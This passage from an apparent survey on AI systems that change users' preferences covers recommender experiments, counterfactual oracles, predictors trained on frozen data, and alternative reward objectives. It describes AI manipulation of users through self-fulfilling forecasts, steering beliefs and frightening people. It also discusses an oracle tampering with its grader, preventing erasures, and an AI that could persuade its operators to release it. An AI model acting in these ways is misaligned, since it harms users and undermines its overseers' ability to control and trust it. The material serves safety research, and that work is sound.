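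The trained network can then simulate users of a new recommender. It estimates a user's preferences, picks an item from the recommender's list, adds the choice to the history and repeats. A company could use this to look for worrying changes in preferences before launch. Because the records contain choices and not preferences, the researchers had to assume a rule connecting the two, which brings back some of the difficulty of specifying a likelihood.

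Ideally, natural preference shifts would be the changes that would occur if users could see and consider everything available. No one can collect that data, so the researchers used a recommender that chooses at random instead. They then valued the items users picked in three ways: by the users' preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed with the random recommender.

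They tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. Some preferences made users more predictable, so a recommender could raise engagement by shifting users towards those preferences. The myopic systems considered only immediate reward, while the reinforcement-learning (RL) systems planned ahead. The penalised versions were trained on all three values with equal weight, and the unpenalised versions only on the first.

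| Recommender | Value by preferences at the time | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Penalised myopic | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Penalised RL | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary RL system drove users into a narrow range of preferences. Users then engaged heavily with the items it showed them, but those items had slightly negative value by the users' initial preferences. The ordinary myopic system shifted users' preferences in the same direction, but less. The penalised RL system got about 30% less engagement than the ordinary RL system. It had the highest sum, as expected, because it was trained to maximise that sum.

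A more useful test is whether the penalty works without access to true preferences. When the researchers trained a penalised RL system entirely on the learned model of users, the system's true sum was 15.52, nearly as high as before. But the learned model overestimated the ordinary RL system's value by natural preferences, giving 2.05 when the true figure was −1.09. It still ranked the penalised system higher, so a company could have used it to choose between the two, but might have been misled if it used it to decide whether the ordinary system was acceptable by itself.

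### Choosing the default

A random recommender also influences users' preferences, and in this simulation it moved them in the opposite direction to the RL system. A company could instead choose a chronological feed, an editor's selection or no recommendations at all, and each might lead to different "natural" preferences.

*Constructive Alignment* treats the choice of baseline as an open question that depends partly on values and context. For an educational system, the right comparison might be a human tutor. The paper also uses the baseline as a limit on influence instead of a source of rewards. It caps how far a system may move a person's expected preferences from the baseline, both at each step and in total. Because this rule compares averages, a system equally likely to push someone to either of two opposite extremes could satisfy it.

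Doing nothing is a poor default when people are already on a harmful path. *Constructive Alignment* gives addiction and discrimination as examples. If a gambler would have gambled more each month without an assistant, the natural baseline includes that growing desire to gamble, and an assistant scored against that baseline has an incentive to support the habit.

A natural baseline can also reward an agent for moving people's preferences away from it. In a later paper (2024), Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, who longs to be a poet but won't become one without encouragement, and who will hate it if he does. Left alone, he would keep his ambition, so an assistant scored by his natural preferences would encourage him to become a poet and remain one. The researchers also considered forbidding any departure from the natural course of a person's preferences. In most of their examples, the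 only system optimal under this rule did nothing.

### When everyone already uses the system

A company can keep a natural baseline by withholding its system from some people. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, describe a control group of nearly two million randomly chosen daily active accounts that Twitter kept on a reverse-chronological feed without personalisation. They used it to study which political groups the algorithm amplified, but a similar control group could show how tastes develop without the algorithm.

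Such a group still doesn't show what life would be like if the algorithm didn't exist. Its members talk to people whose feeds the algorithm arranges and read posts by authors who may be writing to please it. The comparison therefore measures the effect of removing the algorithm from one person's feed, not from society.

Switching the system off for existing users gives a worse baseline. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed shifted users' political opinions in a conservative direction, but switching the other way had no comparable effect. According to Nature Asia's *X’s algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), the study involved nearly 5,000 users, and the effects persisted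 after people returned to the chronological feed.

One likely reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after it was turned off. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, so an existing user's feed still reflects the algorithm's earlier recommendations. A company that treated this feed as a natural baseline would mistake some of the algorithm's influence for the user's own taste.

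Simulations can have the same problem. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models a chronological feed without data on who follows whom, so it assumes that a user follows any account they engaged with at least once in the previous period. But if an algorithm selected what the user saw during that period, it also influenced which accounts they seem to follow.

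Carroll and colleagues proposed working backwards from the behaviour of users whom earlier recommenders had influenced. One network estimates a user's initial preferences from their later behaviour, and another predicts how those preferences would have developed with a different recommender. The records don't include what the same user would have done with a different recommender, so the second network learns by reconstructing what users actually did. At best, this method recovers what someone wanted when the records began. Someone who grew up with recommenders may never have had adult tastes that recommenders hadn't influenced.

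### Corrections that would never have been made

An agent scored by what people would have said may disregard what they actually say. A real correction can still be useful evidence, since a viewer who complains about celebrity clips might well have made the same complaint under the default. But if the agent predicts that they wouldn't have, the complaint doesn't affect its reward function.

Many corrections are of this kind, because people make them when they see a system doing something wrong. The delivery robot described earlier assigns a 60% probability to its user wanting a package at home and 40% to the office. If its default policy is to stay in its dock, then under that policy the user would never see it going the wrong way and would not correct it. The learned reward function would remain a 60:40 mixture, so the real robot heads for the user's home and carries on even if the user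 shouts that the package should go to the office.

A better default is to go to the user and ask where they want the package. The target is then whatever they would answer, and the robot has a reason to find out. The default in the rocks-and-diamonds grid also works because it takes the agent to the user.

The designer still has to decide in advance what the default policy would ask. If the robot's default policy asks only for an address, the robot will learn the address. If the user then shouts that the robot is about to run over the cat, it may learn that a cat is in the way, but not that the user wants it to avoid the cat.

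## Counterfactual oracles and predictors trained on fixed data

Choosing a default policy for a robot is hard because a robot can affect people in many ways. A system that only answers questions affects people only through its answers, which suggests a simpler default in which nobody reads the answers.

Such a system, which researchers call an oracle, can still have an influence incentive. Suppose a company asks an oracle what a viewer will want to watch next month, then shows the viewer the forecast. If the oracle predicts celebrity clips, the viewer may try some out of curiosity and come to like them. An oracle scored on whether its forecasts come true can therefore score well by making self-fulfilling predictions, which come true because people read them.

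### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, assume the worst about the oracle. It is as intelligent as we like, and at least one of its possible answers would persuade people to release it from the computer that confines it. Their remedy, the counterfactual oracle, handles each question in the following steps:

1. Someone asks for the value of a measurable quantity, F, such as a share price in three months' time.
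2. The oracle produces an answer, o.
3. A random device decides, with some small probability, whether to erase the answer. Call the erasure E.
4. After an erasure, nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the true value of F and rewards the oracle for accuracy.
5. Without an erasure, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, and only then read the answer.

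The oracle is rewarded for accuracy only when nobody reads its answer and gets zero reward when somebody does, so it gains nothing by manipulating readers. Since it has to answer before the device determines whether anyone will read the answer, it does best to answer every question as if nobody will. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows this with a twin-network diagram, in which no arrow leads to the reward from the world where people read the answer.

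The oracle can only be trained on questions whose answers an automatic system can score. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. Asking what a viewer will want next month requires an automatic measure of wanting, and if that measure is clicks, the oracle will forecast what the viewer clicks on.

### Why the best answer ignores its readers

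The oracle's reward is I_E × S(F, o), where I_E is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is the scoring rule. Its expected reward is

P(E) × E[S(F, o) | E]

The random device fixes P(E), so the best answer is whichever one maximises the expected score given an erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke use a proper scoring rule, meaning one whose expected value is highest when the answer equals the expected value of F. A common choice is the squared error with a minus sign, −(F − o)². If m is the expected value of F given an erasure, then

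E[−(F − o)² | E] = −Var(F | E) − (m − o)²

Nobody reads o after an erasure, so neither m nor the variance depends on o. The answer affects only the last term, which is highest when o = m. The best answer is therefore the expected outcome given that nobody reads it.

If the oracle were scored on answers that people had read, both m and the variance in the same formula would depend on o. The oracle could then score better by moving the outcome towards its answer or by making the outcome more predictable.

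The argument also requires a random device that the oracle cannot influence. With this scoring rule, every erased answer earns zero or less, so an oracle that could prevent erasures would gain by doing so.

### A company that would earn 6

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 fictional companies, which would earn profits from 0 to 25 if nobody saw a forecast. A published forecast influenced investors and customers, changing the profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. A small neural network had to predict the profits, learning only from erased forecasts.

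Suppose a company would earn 6 if nobody read the forecast. The counterfactual oracle forecasts 6, but once people read the forecast, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. A self-fulfilling forecast p must satisfy p = 4.2 + 0.6p, so p = 10.5.

| Forecast | Profit if nobody reads it | Profit if people read it | Error when people read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| 10.5 | 6 | 10.5 | 0 |

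For someone who only wants an accurate number, 10.5 is the better forecast, but an oracle that learned to give it would be using its effect on investors to improve its score. The counterfactual oracle would forecast 6 however strongly investors reacted. Its forecast still raises the profit by 1.8.

In the experiment, the network's error on erased forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published ones did not. More training can't fix this, because the network is learning to predict what happens when the forecast is erased. A reader who knows how investors react could work out the 7.8 from the 6, but few readers will know this.

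*Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) suggests using the gap between the two kinds of forecast to estimate how manipulative a prediction could be. Here the gap is 4.5. The paper also shows that the design doesn't need a reward function, because an ordinary sequence predictor can do the same job if its history records past erasures and it always predicts the next observation as though another erasure had just occurred.

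People sometimes want a forecast to turn out wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid pandemic. Policymakers impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many cases is above one half, and distancing always keeps cases low. A high forecast prevents the outbreak and a low one allows it, so no published probability is correct. If policymakers would do nothing without a forecast, a counterfactual oracle would predict many cases, which is the warning they need.

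The paper's own solution is to forecast the result of each policy separately, with many cases predicted without distancing and few with it. Both forecasts remain correct after publication if publication affects cases only through the choice of policy. This condition is harder to meet for tastes, because a forecast of what viewers will like can directly change what they like.

### What the evidence costs

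If the device erases one answer in 1,000, an oracle that needs 500 scored answers must be asked about 500,000 questions, which would take nearly 14 years at 100 questions a day. Erasing one answer in ten would cut the total to about 5,000 questions, but users would lose a tenth of the answers they asked for. A designer could train the oracle on old records first and use erasures only to keep it up to date.

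Evidence from erasures keeps arriving, unlike frozen evidence. If a friend changes a viewer's taste, evidence from later erasures will reflect the new taste. But each erasure hides only one answer, and people have already read almost all the earlier ones. The oracle therefore learns what happens when nobody reads the current forecast, in a world that earlier forecasts have already influenced.

This effect can add up. Suppose each year the company would earn the same as the year before if nobody saw a new forecast. The first published forecast is 6 and leads to a profit of 7.8, so the next forecast is 7.8, which leads to a profit of 10.14. After five published forecasts, the profit is about 22. Each forecast would have been correct if nobody had read it, and the oracle never had a reason to push profits up. A viewer's taste could drift in the same way if the viewer read a new forecast of it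 every month.

### Other oracles and later questions

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question after the first oracle's answer is erased, because the first oracle may anticipate this and predict what will happen when people read the second one's answer.

In the company example, suppose two firms run separate oracles with independent erasures, and investors react to whichever forecast they can see. When the first firm's forecast is erased, investors nearly always still see the second firm's forecast, o₂, so the profit is 4.2 + 0.6 × o₂. The first oracle learns to predict that amount, and the second learns to predict 4.2 + 0.6 × o₁. Both end up at about 10.5, the self-fulfilling forecast, although neither could gain by influencing investors. Using one random device to erase both forecasts together would prevent this, but competing firms would have to agree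 to share it.

For the zero reward to protect people, the oracle must also choose its answer only to score well on the current question. An oracle that gave weight to later scores might publish a forecast that made companies easier to predict next year. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require each question to be a separate episode, but dividing time into episodes doesn't guarantee that the oracle will ignore later scores.

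Researchers debated the problem in response to *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019). One commenter imagined an algorithm that leaves a model unchanged when it succeeds and randomises it when it fails. Like population-based training, this algorithm would favour models whose actions also lead to later success. Dai thought that gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps to reduce its current error, should work against sacrificing accuracy now for accuracy later. Christiano agreed that most common algorithms don't optimise across episodes. AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger replied that a trained model might still pursue longer-term goals if such models are simpler or easier for training to find. The two positions are compatible, since an algorithm that doesn't reward long-term planning may still produce a model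 that plans for the long term.

### An oracle as an ordinary learner

Dai's post describes the counterfactual oracle as a supervised learner, meaning it learns from examples with known correct answers. It keeps learning while in use, from examples chosen at random after it has answered, and its answers don't influence the correct ones. Christiano had argued for a similar scheme, reasoning that a learner that can't tell which examples will count must behave the same way on all of them. That guarantee covers how the oracle answers, but it doesn't prevent a forecast of 6 from being wrong once people have read it.

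Seen this way, the oracle has the usual problems of machine learning, such as the risk of performing badly while it adjusts to a change in the world. It also has some stranger ones. For example, it might predict that a hostile agent will take control of its training signal, and then give answers that suit that agent. Dai thought it misleading to call the design safe while such problems remained.

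Even the automatic scoring is disputed. Dai first argued that the oracle couldn't cheat a grader that only measured the distance between its answer and the outcome. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, objected that the grader is a physical machine that the oracle might tamper with. Christiano replied that gradient descent wouldn't optimise for tampering, so the question was what goal the trained model would end up with. A model that minimises its real error and one that minimises the error the grader records behave identically until there is a chance to tamper. Dai then noticed that even the model minimising its real error could do so by changing the outcome. A safe model would have to act as if it had no influence on the outcome, even when it did, and Dai wondered whether training could reliably produce such unnatural behaviour.

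### Erasing answers only in the model

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an oracle that works without erasing any real answers. The oracle learns how the world works from real records, then builds a separate planning model in which people always see a blank screen. It finds the answer that best predicts events in that model and shows that answer to real users.

Users no longer lose any answers, but the oracle has to predict a situation missing from its records, because real people never see a blank screen. Holtman suggests using earlier occasions when people received an answer to a different question. If that answer revealed nothing about the present question, their position was much the same as if they had seen a blank screen. The alternative is to erase some real answers after all. Neither option solves the problem of a second oracle, since people facing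 the imagined blank screen might consult one.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) recommends that people commit to ignoring the predictor's output whenever a true random number generator gives a certain result, and then ask the predictor what happens in an imagined world where it does. The commitment makes that world less strange, and even a deceptive system couldn't manipulate the generator's result. The paper also recommends imagining a world with no other predictors, or one in which people ignore them all.

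### Training a predictor on fixed data

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. To avoid self-fulfilling predictions, it could forecast events in a simulated world in which it didn't exist or had no effect. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that such a forecast describes the wrong world. It assumes that people won't read the answer, but they ask the question because they intend to read it.

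*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a predictor trained on a fixed dataset. The predictor can forecast the effects of its own answers, but nothing in its training rewards it for having those effects. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from its starting assumptions and the dataset, so nothing that happens after deployment can change the target.

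The dataset keeps what people said separate from what is true. If someone says red is the best colour, the dataset records that they said so, and the predictor must estimate separately whether they really prefer red. Similarly, a viewer's claim to love documentaries would be evidence about their taste but would not settle it.

Bengio and colleagues also forbid developers to reward or select a predictor because of what happens when people use it. A company would break this rule if it saved several versions of a model trained on the same frozen data and kept whichever produced the most engagement. Developers may add later outcomes to a larger dataset for a new training run, but the new predictor would then learn from people whom the old one had already influenced.

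Since the predictor can forecast its own effects, it can also help to find a forecast that stays correct when people read it. A separate program, the scaffold, searches for a value q that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(release q))

The right-hand side is the predictor's answer to question y in context x, assuming the scaffold releases q. For the company that would earn 6, the scaffold would release 10.5. The design therefore permits self-fulfilling forecasts. If there are several such forecasts, the scaffold chooses between them by a written rule that people can check, such as taking the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm. If there are none, it can release the forecast that comes closest to being self-fulfilling.

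### How far consequence invariance goes

Bengio and colleagues state the ban on rewarding consequences mathematically. They consider relabellings of future events that change neither the past nor any of the predictor's starting probabilities, such as swapping heads and tails for every future toss of a fair coin. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats a predictor and its relabelled version alike.

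In their example, a counter moves one step left or right at a time. The chance that it moves right equals the probability the predictor announces, as long as that probability is between 1/4 and 3/4, so every forecast in that range is correct. A predictor could steer the counter towards +5 by announcing 3/4 whenever the counter was below 5 and 1/4 whenever it was above. But swapping left and right leaves the starting probabilities unchanged, so an invariant predictor that favours right at +1 must favour left equally strongly at −1. The steering predictor favours right at both, so it is not invariant, and no invariant predictor can steer the counter to +5 from both sides.

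It could still steer the counter to 0, because mirroring leaves that policy unchanged. The protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which Bengio and colleagues call a critical caveat but do not analyse. There may be few symmetries for preferences. Documentaries and celebrity clips differ in so many ways that swapping them would change the probabilities of many other events. The formal property may then do little to rule out steering a viewer from one to the other, although the ban on rewarding consequences would still apply.

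Only the training process has to be invariant. The ideal posterior is also invariant, but a partly trained predictor may not be, because of its errors.

### What the safety bound assumes

Training without a reward for manipulation could still produce a manipulative predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues therefore add a guardrail, which uses the predictor to estimate whether releasing an answer would make a specified harm more likely, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind this guardrail would still raise the risk of that harm above a set limit. Their main theorem is

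P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

Before training, predictors can be grouped into narrow bands by how far they are from the ideal posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and C is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share in any band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

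The proof is short. After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C times its original share, and so at most C × R. Averaging over the bands gives the same limit. Showing that C and R are small is harder, and Bengio and colleagues offer arguments for this, not measurements. The theorem requires only that C be finite, so C × R could be greater than 1, and the bound would then rule nothing out because a share can never exceed 1.

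Bengio and colleagues argue that R should be small because serious harm usually requires many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot causes serious harm only if it misjudges 100 critical messages for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. But a single false belief, such as that flattery never harms anyone, could cause all 10,000 mistakes at once. If 1% of predictors held that belief, R would be at least 1%.

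They argue that C is small because training has no signal pointing towards dangerous predictors, so it could favour them only through an accidental correlation. They suggest testing the claim about R by searching for dangerous predictors within narrow bands. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not prove it.

The safety case also needs the ideal posterior to be safe with the guardrail in place. Checking answers individually doesn't establish this, because many acceptable answers could be harmful in combination, for example by slowly changing someone's tastes. The guardrail also checks only for the harm its designers specified, so it would protect people's preferences only if the designers had defined which changes count as harmful.

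Bengio and colleagues exclude mistakes caused by too little data, deliberate misuse, and agents built on top of the predictor. They also leave open what happens when several predictors interact, which was also a problem for counterfactual oracles. The design is still a set of requirements, and they haven't yet given an algorithm for turning ordinary text into the dataset it needs.

### Answering with a range

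When several forecasts would each come true if announced, someone or something has to choose between them. Heitzig gives the example of a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. Announcing 10% makes 10% correct, and the same is true of 80% and 90%. The number the oracle picks affects her future, but nothing in her question determines which one it picks.

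Heitzig's solution is to report a set of values chosen by a fixed rule. For any set an oracle might announce, there is some resulting probability of success. People may also narrow the set down and act on only part of it, so the rule considers every subset. It asks for the smallest set C that satisfies

C = {the probability of success if the oracle announced C′, for every C′ contained in C}

The empty set is one of the subsets and represents a refusal to answer, so C always includes what would happen without a forecast. Heitzig proves that a smallest such set always exists. If the announcement makes no difference, that set contains only the ordinary forecast.

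The result is simplest when the answer has to be an interval, a higher forecast never leads to a lower outcome, and two technical conditions hold. These are that small changes in the forecast have small effects, and that announcing a range never leads to an outcome outside those that its individual values would produce. The answer then runs from the outcome without a forecast to the self-fulfilling value that people would reach by repeatedly updating their forecast from there. For the company that would earn 6, the updates go 6, 7.8, 8.88 and on towards 10.5, so the oracle would report a range from 6, the counterfactual forecast, to 10.5, the self-fulfilling one.

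If the founder would have a 40% chance of success without a forecast and her case met the same conditions, the range would be 10% to 40%. The range omits 80% and 90% because repeated updating from 40% leads down to 10%. Heitzig also describes a version that includes every self-fulfilling value. In a worked example where uncertainty unsettles the founder, this version gives a range of 10% to 90%, which would be little help to her in making a decision.

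The oracle no longer chooses the answer, but a designer still has to choose between these versions in advance. Heitzig doesn't try to stop answers from influencing people, since people consult an oracle to learn something they can act on. A range of forecasts about a viewer's taste could still change that taste. To calculate the range, the oracle must also estimate how people would react to many answers it never gives, but it can learn only from the outcome that follows the answer it does give.

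## How an agent with frozen evidence can still change people

Suppose the designer closed the records before launch, nobody can tamper with them, and the reward function learned from them describes the person accurately. The agent still advises that person, and its advice can change what they want. Because the evidence is frozen, the agent gains nothing by making the person easier to please, but it may have other reasons to change them, or may change them by accident.

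### A standard that can change at every step

The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, has states, actions, probabilities for what each action leads to, and one reward function. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues added the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how they judge the agent, including their preferences, beliefs and mood. In the resulting model, a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, an action can change both the world and the person:

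T(s_t+1, θ_t+1 | s_t, θ_t, a_t)

An action a_t has some probability of taking the world from state s_t to s_t+1 and the person from cognitive state θ_t to θ_t+1. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ, which can also score actions that the agent takes while the person is in a different cognitive state. For example, someone planning to drink can say while sober what they want their friends to do later that evening, and may disagree once drunk.

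The designer has to decide which θ scores each step. The choice doesn't matter if one policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. If there is no such policy, the researchers call the problem normatively ambiguous. Treating θ as another part of the world doesn't remove this choice, since the designer still has to say whose judgement counts.

### Converting Bob and keeping him converted

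The example of Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories until he believes them, is normatively ambiguous. At each step the system either exposes him to conspiracy theories, which makes or keeps him a believer, or does nothing, which returns him to his unconverted state. Unconverted Bob scores each exposure at −100 and being left alone at +10. Converted Bob scores exposure at +100 and being left alone at −100. If Bob starts unconverted, the totals over ten steps are:

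| Who scores each step | System does nothing | System exposes Bob every time |
|---|---|---|
| Unconverted Bob | 100 | −1,000 |
| Converted Bob | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bob as he is at that step | 100 | 800 |

A system scored by Bob's present tastes therefore converts him. Carroll and colleagues proved a more general result for people with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change from one to the other. A system scored by present tastes will make the change if it plans far enough ahead and the best long-run average score is higher after the change than without it.

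Scoring every step by Bob's initial tastes protects him only if he starts unconverted. If he is already a believer when the evidence is frozen, the system exposes him at every step, because he would recover after one step without exposure. If a friend talked him out of his beliefs halfway through, the system would convert him again, because the frozen reward function would still score exposure at +100 even though Bob would now score it at −100.

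Carroll and colleagues give a more realistic example of this lock-in, a therapy chatbot with a reward model learned from a client who, at the time, endorsed unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may go on encouraging those patterns even if the client would otherwise have come to question them. Retraining the reward model may not help, because someone who is locked in can simply repeat that this is what they want. (Whole populations can also become locked in.)

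### Changing someone to serve their old goal

A system that ignores later preferences can still have a reason to change them. One example is Derek, the reluctant poet, whom Carroll and colleagues adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An assistant scored by his initial ambition, or by his natural preferences, makes him a poet and keeps him one, because his later unhappiness doesn't lower its score. In the model, he rates each step of his life as a poet at −10, and the method sets no limit on how low that rating could go.

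An agent that planned at each step using Derek's current preferences would stop encouraging him once he was unhappy, but by then it would already have encouraged him to become a poet.

Derek's change of heart could be seen as only an unfortunate side effect, since the assistant scored well because he became a poet, not because he came to hate it. Under the path test, an agent has a control incentive over a variable only if it can affect its score through that variable, so the assistant has no control incentive over Derek's later preferences. Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition. They say an agent has an incentive to influence a person's preferences if, under every best policy, those preferences develop differently than they would if the agent did nothing. Derek's case meets this definition.

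Another of their examples meets even the narrower test. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so an assistant scored by his original target can get him to drink two units only by making him aim for three, which it does by frightening him about dehydration. The path from the assistant's warnings to the score runs through Charlie's new target and then what he drinks. His situation improves from −1 to 0 by his original standard, but it is −5 by his new one, because he is anxious and still one unit short. The researchers admit that this example is implausible, but a fitness app that makes people ashamed of missing a day would work similarly.

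So an agent that ignores later preferences can still have an incentive to influence people. It no longer gains by making a person easier to please, but it can gain by changing them if the change helps achieve their old goal.

Freezing the evidence can also remove a useful restraint. Clickbait attracts more clicks at first, but users become disillusioned and click less. A recommender that is scored on real clicks and plans far enough ahead will mostly avoid clickbait, which is one reason YouTube explored longer planning horizons. If it is instead scored by the tastes of a user who is not yet disillusioned, it will keep serving clickbait, because the later disappointment doesn't affect its score.

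### Eight ways to decide whose judgement counts

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, each of which combines the judgements of a person's different versions in its own way:

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What influence remains | How cautious the agent becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Changes that raise later scores enough to repay their cost, such as converting Bob | Not cautious, especially over long periods |
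| Final reward | The person at the end | Anything that leaves them approving of what happened | Least cautious; it converts Bob even if there is only one step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Lock-in, and changes that come with serving old goals, as with Derek | Cautious only where the initial person would object |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the agent | Changes that this person's goals call for, again as with Derek | Avoids some lock-in, but gives up on helping people improve on their natural course |
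| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the agent must leave the natural course of their preferences unchanged | None, compared with doing nothing | Very cautious; it does nothing in most of the examples |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking only at the next action | Influence that pays immediately, such as clickbait | Avoids slow manipulation, but can't plan ahead for good purposes either |
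| Privileged reward | One version, chosen by the designer | Whatever serves that version's goals, even if it changes the person into someone else | Depends on the designer's choice |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Only changes that every version finds at least as good as inaction | Very cautious; it often does nothing |

Several of these roughly match existing methods. Training a recommender to maximise clicks over time is close to real-time reward. Standard chatbot training resembles final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them. Designs that learn a reward function once and then optimise it, including the one that infers Alice's preferences from her room, come closest to initial reward.

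Real-time reward can override a preference that people never lose, even though it may seem to respect them most. Suppose someone scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, they would score being left alone at 25 and further influence at 20. They would rather be left alone both before and after the influence. But over ten steps, a system that influences them on the first nine earns 185, while one that always leaves them alone earns 50. Adding up these scores assumes that a point means the same to the person before and after the influence, which may not be true.

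Myopic reward has a different problem. A system may plan further ahead than it appears to. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video using predictions of how long people would watch over the whole session. Carroll and colleagues showed that such a system will approach the policy that plans for the whole session if its predictions are accurate enough and a company repeatedly retrains it on the sessions its recommendations produce.

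No objective based only on the scores can be right in every case. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and her AI trainer can nudge her to work out. She hates nudges when she is tired but welcomes them once she has some energy. Carroll and colleagues gave her the same scores as Bob, so a rule that leaves unconverted Bob alone also leaves Diana on the couch, and a rule that gets her moving also converts him. To treat the two cases differently, a designer must also judge which version of each person to trust.

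### Changes that every version would accept

ParetoUD, the last objective in the table, is meant to avoid that judgement. It allows a policy π only if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction), for every θ that the person could reach

Here EU_θ(π) is the expected total score of π if the person in cognitive state θ judged every step. The researchers call such a policy unambiguously desirable. The agent must then choose a Pareto-efficient policy, meaning that no other permitted policy is better for one version of the person without being worse for another.

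This rule sometimes allows the agent to help. Taylor is stuck choosing between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher all agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome, so the agent may encourage either career. But the rule doesn't determine which, and the agent's arbitrary choice could decide Taylor's career.

The agent must do nothing with Bob, because unconverted Bob would rather be left alone than exposed, and his objection forbids exposure no matter how much converted Bob would approve. Derek and Diana also each have a version that objects. Since every version has a veto, when an agent could change someone in many ways, every action may be bad by at least one version's standards. This could rule out much of what a tutor or therapist does, if the person would initially rather be left alone. Carroll and colleagues suggest that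 if inaction is the only acceptable option, designers should consider whether to build the system at all.

The rule can also allow too much. It lets the assistant frighten Charlie into aiming for three units of water, because every version of him would rather he drank two units than one. Anxiety comes with the higher target, but a version of Charlie that already has that target counts the anxiety whether or not the assistant acts, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Reward functions in this model can score the agent's actions and what happens in the world, but not the change from one reward function to another, so Charlie can't directly express an objection to becoming a more anxious person.

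These examples are deliberately simple, and the researchers assume that everyone's preferences are known. The examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail with real people.

### Side effects of serving a frozen taste

An agent can also change people when the change does not improve its score. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user whose present world-view makes them most interested in content that happens to radicalise them.

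Suppose the documentary viewer originally clicks on 40% of nature documentaries and 50% of documentaries about government cover-ups, and that watching many cover-up documentaries makes people distrust everyone in public life. Over 100 steps, a recommender scored by the viewer's original taste scores 40 by recommending nature documentaries and 50 by recommending cover-up documentaries, so it recommends the cover-up documentaries. It would do the same if those documentaries had no effect on the viewer's beliefs. The path test therefore finds no incentive to make the viewer distrustful, even though the recommendations have that effect.

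Farquhar and colleagues leave these incentivised side effects for future research. In their simulation, even a random recommender changed readers' interests, and accurate recommenders changed them faster. Improving the frozen model could therefore make the side effects worse.

### Evidence that earlier systems had already shaped

An earlier system may already have converted Bob before the evidence is frozen. The same can happen to the documentary viewer. Suppose a previous recommender spent ten steps pushing celebrity clips, and the records now show that the viewer clicks on 80% of clips and 40% of documentaries. A new recommender scored by this frozen taste will serve clips and earn 80 over 100 steps. It has no incentive to steer the viewer, but it will keep serving a taste that the previous recommender created.

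*Constructive Alignment* reviews psychological research in which people came to value an option more after choosing it, especially when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. If a recommender chose the options, it may have influenced both the recorded choice and the person's later preferences. Asking people what they want can also affect their preferences. For example, more people favour a medical treatment when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate.

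Since late 2022, chatbots have added to the problem. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated that about 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited, compared with almost none before 2022. The researchers sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrected for AI detectors' errors, partly by checking how often the detectors flagged pages from before 2022. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

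AI text was most common on the kinds of sites where a designer might look for ordinary people's own words. It appeared on 27.5% of pages from the sites with the fewest important links, which include personal pages, small businesses and local organisations, compared with 11.6% of pages from the most central sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. Visokay and colleagues also cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025, which found AI use in roughly 9%, mostly at small local outlets.

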